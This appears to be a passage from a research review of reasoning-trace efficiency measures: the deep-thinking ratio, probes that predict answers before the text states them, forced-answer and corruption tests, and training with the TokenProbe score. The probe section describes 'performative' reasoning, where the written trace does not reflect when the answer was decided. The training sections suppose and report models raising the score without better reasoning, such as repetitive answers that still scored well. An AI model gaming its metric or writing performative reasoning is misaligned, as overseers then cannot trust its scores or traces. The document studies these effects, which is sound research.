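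The whole advantage comes from one variant, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, whose longer answers were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks. Without that variant, brevity averages 0.75 and the ratio 0.68. The ratio does work whether the model writes too much or too little, whereas someone who relies on brevity has to know in advance which applies. But the ratio's sign also flipped in two combinations, both on the 2024 AIME, to −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

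These correlations are between group averages, which makes them look much stronger than they would for individual answers. Suppose the five groups got 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62% of answers right. The correlation across groups would be 1, but across individual answers it would be about 0.03. Chen, Peng and colleagues don't say whether they sorted the answers separately for each question. If they sorted all the answers together, most of those with high ratios may have come from easy questions.

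The result also depends on the details of the method. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence changed GPT-OSS-120B's correlation on the 2025 AIME from 0.869 to −0.698. The researchers suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is unstable when early layers spread their predictions over many tokens. They chose the method's two thresholds after comparing several values on one of the four benchmarks.

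Higher effort settings lowered GPT-OSS-120B's ratio but raised its accuracy. Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that at these settings the model spreads its computation over more tokens, each needing less revision in the late layers. They warn that ratios may not be comparable between models or between settings of the same model.

The ratio measures the share of tokens that are deep-thinking, not their number. In one pair of answers to an AIME problem about two circles, the wrong answer, which ended with a guess, had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, and the right one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%. That is about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens in the wrong answer and about 710 in the right one. If each such token is a unit of thinking, the model thought about five times as much when it got the answer wrong.

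### Voting with the ratio

Choosing among several answers to the same question is a better test, since the question's difficulty can't explain the result. Chen, Peng and colleagues had a model start 48 answers to each problem and calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each. They let the half with the highest ratios finish and took the most common answer among them. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing which answers to count, by average accuracy (%) on the four benchmarks.

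| Answers in the vote | GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 84.8 | 77.8 |
| Half with the highest ratio | 85.7 | 79.9 |
| Half with the highest self-certainty | 83.2 | 77.1 |
| Shortest half | 81.5 | 77.9 |
| Longest half | 80.0 | 72.9 |

The vote by ratio was at least as accurate as the full vote on every benchmark and used about half the tokens. The gains in accuracy were small. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 92.7% to 94.7%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30, and the full vote's score is listed as 90.0% in a second table in the paper. The main comparison also doesn't include a vote among 24 answers picked at random, which would also use about half the tokens and might lose little accuracy.

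Scoring only the first 50 tokens worked about as well as scoring the complete trace (94.7% against 94.0% on the 2025 AIME), although an average answer had about 6,400 tokens. In the example with the two circles, the first 50 tokens do little more than restate the problem, so a score from them can't measure how much thinking went into the solution. It may instead identify attempts that start well, which would fit Wang and colleagues' view that wrong traces often begin badly.

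In *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) applied the same two thresholds to three R1-Distill models and concluded that the method marks too many tokens to be informative by itself. This may be partly due to their stricter definition of settling, which requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in all remaining layers. Tokens therefore settle later, and more of them count as deep.

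Yauw and colleagues also identified tokens where the last layer carried an unusually large amount of information about the correct answer. Depending on the model and subject, 63% to 94% of these were also deep-thinking tokens. The researchers see this as evidence that tokens important to the answer take more computation. But a large overlap could arise by chance if most tokens are deep-thinking. The overlap also doesn't show whether the ratio predicts accuracy, the claim that most needs independent testing.

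### Answers that exist before the text states them

If a model's answer is fixed long before the trace ends, the later steps can't have produced it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a small classifier on the model's internal activations, to predict its final answer. They also made the models answer partway through their traces. For comparison, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text so far and asked which option the trace had settled on, if any.

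A probe that read a single token's activations did little better than chance. The successful version combined the activations of all the tokens so far and learned which ones to weight more heavily.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions from 57 subjects, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while the text reader could do so only much later. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose during the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope between the probe and the text reader was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, the text reader's accuracy tracked the probe's less closely in that model.

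One MMLU-Redux question asks what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before DeepSeek-R1 wrote anything. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's prediction did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

Another question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's confidence rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the trace, and the probe's prediction switched along with the answer in the text. A system that stopped as soon as the probe reached 90% would have returned the wrong answer. The rest of a trace can therefore still be useful after the probe is confident, because some later steps are checks that occasionally change the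 answer.

Boppana and colleagues tested how much the remaining text mattered by stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. This kept 97% of the original accuracy on both benchmarks, saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux with a 95% threshold and 50% on GPQA Diamond with an 80% threshold. (The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% and 30% respectively.) By this test, most of the text after the threshold was padding, but the 3% loss in accuracy suggests that some of it was useful.

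Hesitation, marked by words such as "wait", was more common when the model was uncertain. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. In these traces, 2.0% of steps contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in the others. However, Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when the model hesitated and when the probe's prediction changed.

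The probe found the final answer to MMLU-Redux questions later in the trace for the smaller R1-Distill models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) than for the full DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Whether a given piece of text is padding or necessary working could therefore depend on the size of the model that wrote it.

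### When the forced answer stops changing

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning and recorded when the answer last changed. They report that Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the trace for only 32% of queries, and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. That share depends greatly on the task.

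| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer changed | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort: answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 12.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 43.9% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 25.3% |
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 80.6% | 90.1% |

The table includes every change, however brief, while the average of 32% seems to leave out changes that lasted only a few sentences. These brief changes averaged about one to two per trace on the multiple-choice questions and three to six on the mathematics problems, depending on the model. A single forced answer is therefore a noisy predictor of the model's final answer.

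"Decide early" is a fair description of tool selection, where the model nearly always picked the same tool it would have picked with no reasoning. On the mathematics problems, though, Qwen3-4B's answer stayed the same throughout in only about one trace in five. Even that figure may be too high, because Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable next token of each numerical answer. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, this method would miss a change from 236 to 246.

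A model can write a lot after its answer has stopped changing. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 847 tokens after the last change, or 43% of its reasoning. On three harder benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME, models wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning tokens after that point.

The figures are an upper limit on what a system could save by stopping early, because no one can know that a change was the last one until the trace is finished. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict, at the end of each sentence, whether the current answer matched the final one. Stopping when the probe was confident saved about 500 tokens per query in Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Saving 1,000 tokens on the mathematics problems lowered it by roughly 4%. A probe trained on all four tasks did about as well as separate ones, so the signs that an answer has settled may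 be similar across tasks.

### The answer line that misled corruption tests

Researchers also test whether a written step matters by putting an error in it and checking whether the answer changes. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a flaw in these corruption tests. Solutions in common benchmarks often end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model may simply copy that number.

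Garcia gave Qwen2.5-3B complete solutions to GSM8K problems and corrupted one third of each solution at a time, for example by swapping plus for minus or adding one to a number. Accuracy stayed at about 97% when the errors were in the first or middle third, but fell to 21% when they were in the last third. When Garcia removed the answer line and corrupted the rest of the last third, accuracy fell by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. This suggests that most of the earlier drop came from errors in the answer line rather than in the last reasoning steps.

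A second experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Steps | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Right | 95 | 98.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 35.3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 4.7 |

Errors in the steps hardly mattered when the answer line was correct, and correct steps led to the right answer in only a minority of cases when the line was wrong. The line's position also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in 59% of cases when it came at the end of the solution, but in only 2% when it was in a heading before the question.

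The effect was weaker in larger models. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, Mistral-7B followed the line 98% of the time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B 1%. All three are fairly small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would treat a contradictory solution. A model that copies the answer line may also still be able to follow the steps. With the line removed, Qwen2.5-3B solved 58% of one set of problems from the steps alone, compared with 6% from the question alone.

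Garcia recommends that anyone running a corruption test check how well the model does without the solution, note where the answer appears in the solution, and corrupt each part in turn. Forcing an early answer is most informative before a result appears in the trace, because after that the model may just repeat it.

### Answers that do build step by step

Garcia also had two models write their own solutions to 200 GSM8K problems and forced them to answer after each step. In a separate test, a model received part of a correct solution instead of writing its own. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

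| Steps available | Qwen2.5-3B's own | Qwen2.5-7B's own | Correct solution supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 27 | 14 | 53 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 77 |
| All | 56 | 49 | 99 |

After its first step, each model could answer fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually got right. In the "New World Order" trace, by contrast, the answer was there from the beginning.

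The two findings are compatible. GSM8K problems are easy for people, but each step uses the result of an earlier one, and a small model usually can't do several such steps in a single pass. A large model can immediately recall the answer to a history question that people may find hard. Written steps seem to matter most when the model can't get the answer without writing, as the theorems about dependent steps would lead us to expect. How hard people find a question is a less reliable guide to how much the steps matter.

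Garcia's result also doesn't rule out padding later in a trace, because the 5% figure covers only the first step. A model that reached its answer in the third step could then restate it ten times.

### Scoring tokens by how probable they were

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, the source of the earlier test with Qwen-4B's thinking mode on and off, proposes a measure that needs only the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. It takes the logarithm of each probability, subtracts the trace's average, and divides by the standard deviation:

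$$\text{NormLP}_t = \frac{\ell_t - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

A token with a positive value was more predictable than the trace's average. The share of such tokens is the trace's TokenProbe score.

Suppose a model gave the five tokens in a trace probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05. The average log probability is −0.73, and four of the five tokens are above it, so the score is 0.8. The one improbable token lowers the average so much that even the token with a probability of 0.6 counts as predictable.

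In tests on Qwen-4B and Qwen-8B, the highest-scoring quarter of answers was 31.4% more accurate than the lowest-scoring quarter and used 57% fewer tokens. Question difficulty could explain both differences, since easy questions may produce answers that are confident, short and correct.

The researchers also examined the word "Wait" at four places in one trace. At tokens 54 and 103, it had positive values and introduced useful corrections. At tokens 575 and 1,273, its values were −3.87 and −4.13, and the last one led to about 700 tokens of questioning a step the model had already confirmed. This is only an illustration, because it covers just four words from one trace.

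The TokenProbe score and the deep-thinking ratio both correlated with accuracy in their own tests, but they respond differently to repetition. If we add 15 tokens with a probability of 0.99 to the five-token trace, as a model might by repeating the question, the TokenProbe score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The same padding would probably lower the deep-thinking ratio, since predictable tokens tend to settle early.

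### What happened when training used the score

Chen, Peng and colleagues used the deep-thinking ratio only to select answers. Keeping the better half of 48 answers applies very little optimisation pressure, with a KL divergence of about 0.7, compared with about 6 for picking the best of 1,000. Training a model to raise the ratio would be a much harder test. The model could leave out easy words, which would raise its ratio without improving its reasoning. If the trace with 180 deep-thinking tokens lost 400 tokens that settled early, its ratio would rise from 0.18 to 0.30. The model might also learn to use unexpected wording, if early layers are worse at predicting it.

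The researchers behind TokenProbe did train models using their measure. They searched each trace for the short windows of text with the highest total NormLP and called the tokens in them core tokens. One of their two methods adjusts each token's advantage in GRPO when the answer is right:

$$\hat{A}_t + \beta\left(\alpha\,\text{NormLP}_t\,[\text{core}] - \lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\,T - T_{\text{limit}})}{T}\,[\text{not core}]\right)$$

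$T$ is the trace's length, and each bracket is 1 if the description fits the token and 0 if it doesn't. Core tokens get a bonus, and non-core tokens get a penalty once the trace exceeds a limit, which tightens during training. If a trace has 4,000 tokens and the limit is 2,000, the penalty for each non-core token is half of $\lambda$, before scaling by $\beta$. The other method doesn't change the advantages. It discourages non-core tokens in overlong traces through the term that keeps a model close to its starting point. Both methods therefore combine the measure with a length penalty.

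The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and the average number of tokens per answer.

| Starting model | Before training | Penalty outside the core | Core bonus and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.7%, 5,890 | 42.3%, 2,023 | 36.3%, 1,806 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 59.6%, 4,741 | 56.1%, 1,698 | 55.9%, 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4%, 6,132 | 61.0%, 1,886 | 62.3%, 2,026 |
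| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 59.6%, 5,515 | 62.0%, 2,919 | 62.6%, 2,992 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.9%, 6,252 | 62.7%, 1,476 | 68.3%, 2,313 |

The savings are large, and accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of where it began. The gains in accuracy are less convincing, because the tests stopped every answer at 8,192 tokens. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME problems, so many of its answers must have hit that limit before finishing. The trained model could score higher just because more of its answers finished within the limit.

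Ordinary GRPO is a more informative baseline. It brought Qwen3-0.6B to 42.3% with 4,461 tokens, and the penalty outside the core reached the same accuracy with fewer than half as many. The method with the core bonus scored between 36.1% and 39.9% in three settings, below ordinary GRPO each time. Within those runs, a larger bonus raised accuracy from 36.3% to 39.9% and added about 370 tokens. The comparison doesn't include an equally strong length penalty that ignores which tokens are core, so it can't show how much of the saving depended on the measure.

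*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* also compares the trained models with much larger ones. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 54.4%, but only when Gemini was limited to about 2,000 tokens per answer.

Training with the penalty outside the core raised Qwen3-4B's TokenProbe score from about 0.84 to over 0.92, while its benchmark accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.0%. Before anyone trained on the score, higher scores had gone with much better accuracy, but raising the score by training did not improve accuracy. We would expect this if easy questions had been producing both high scores and right answers. The training still achieved its main aim of saving tokens.

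When the researchers pushed too hard for short traces, models repeated themselves, and their answers got longer as accuracy collapsed. Repeated mistakes can be highly predictable, so a repetitive answer can still score well. In some training set-ups, the relation between confidence and correctness reversed.

Training a model on traces with their low-scoring tokens removed also failed. Useful self-corrections often begin with an improbable word, so the compression removed some of them along with the detours. The remaining steps then depended on missing text.

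*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on its own truncated reasoning instead of scoring tokens. In one GSM8K example, the original Qwen3-4B repeatedly restates quantities and rechecks simple arithmetic, while the trained version reaches the same answer with a shorter trace that keeps the essential calculations. Examples in which both versions are right can't show how often the omitted checks would have caught a mistake.
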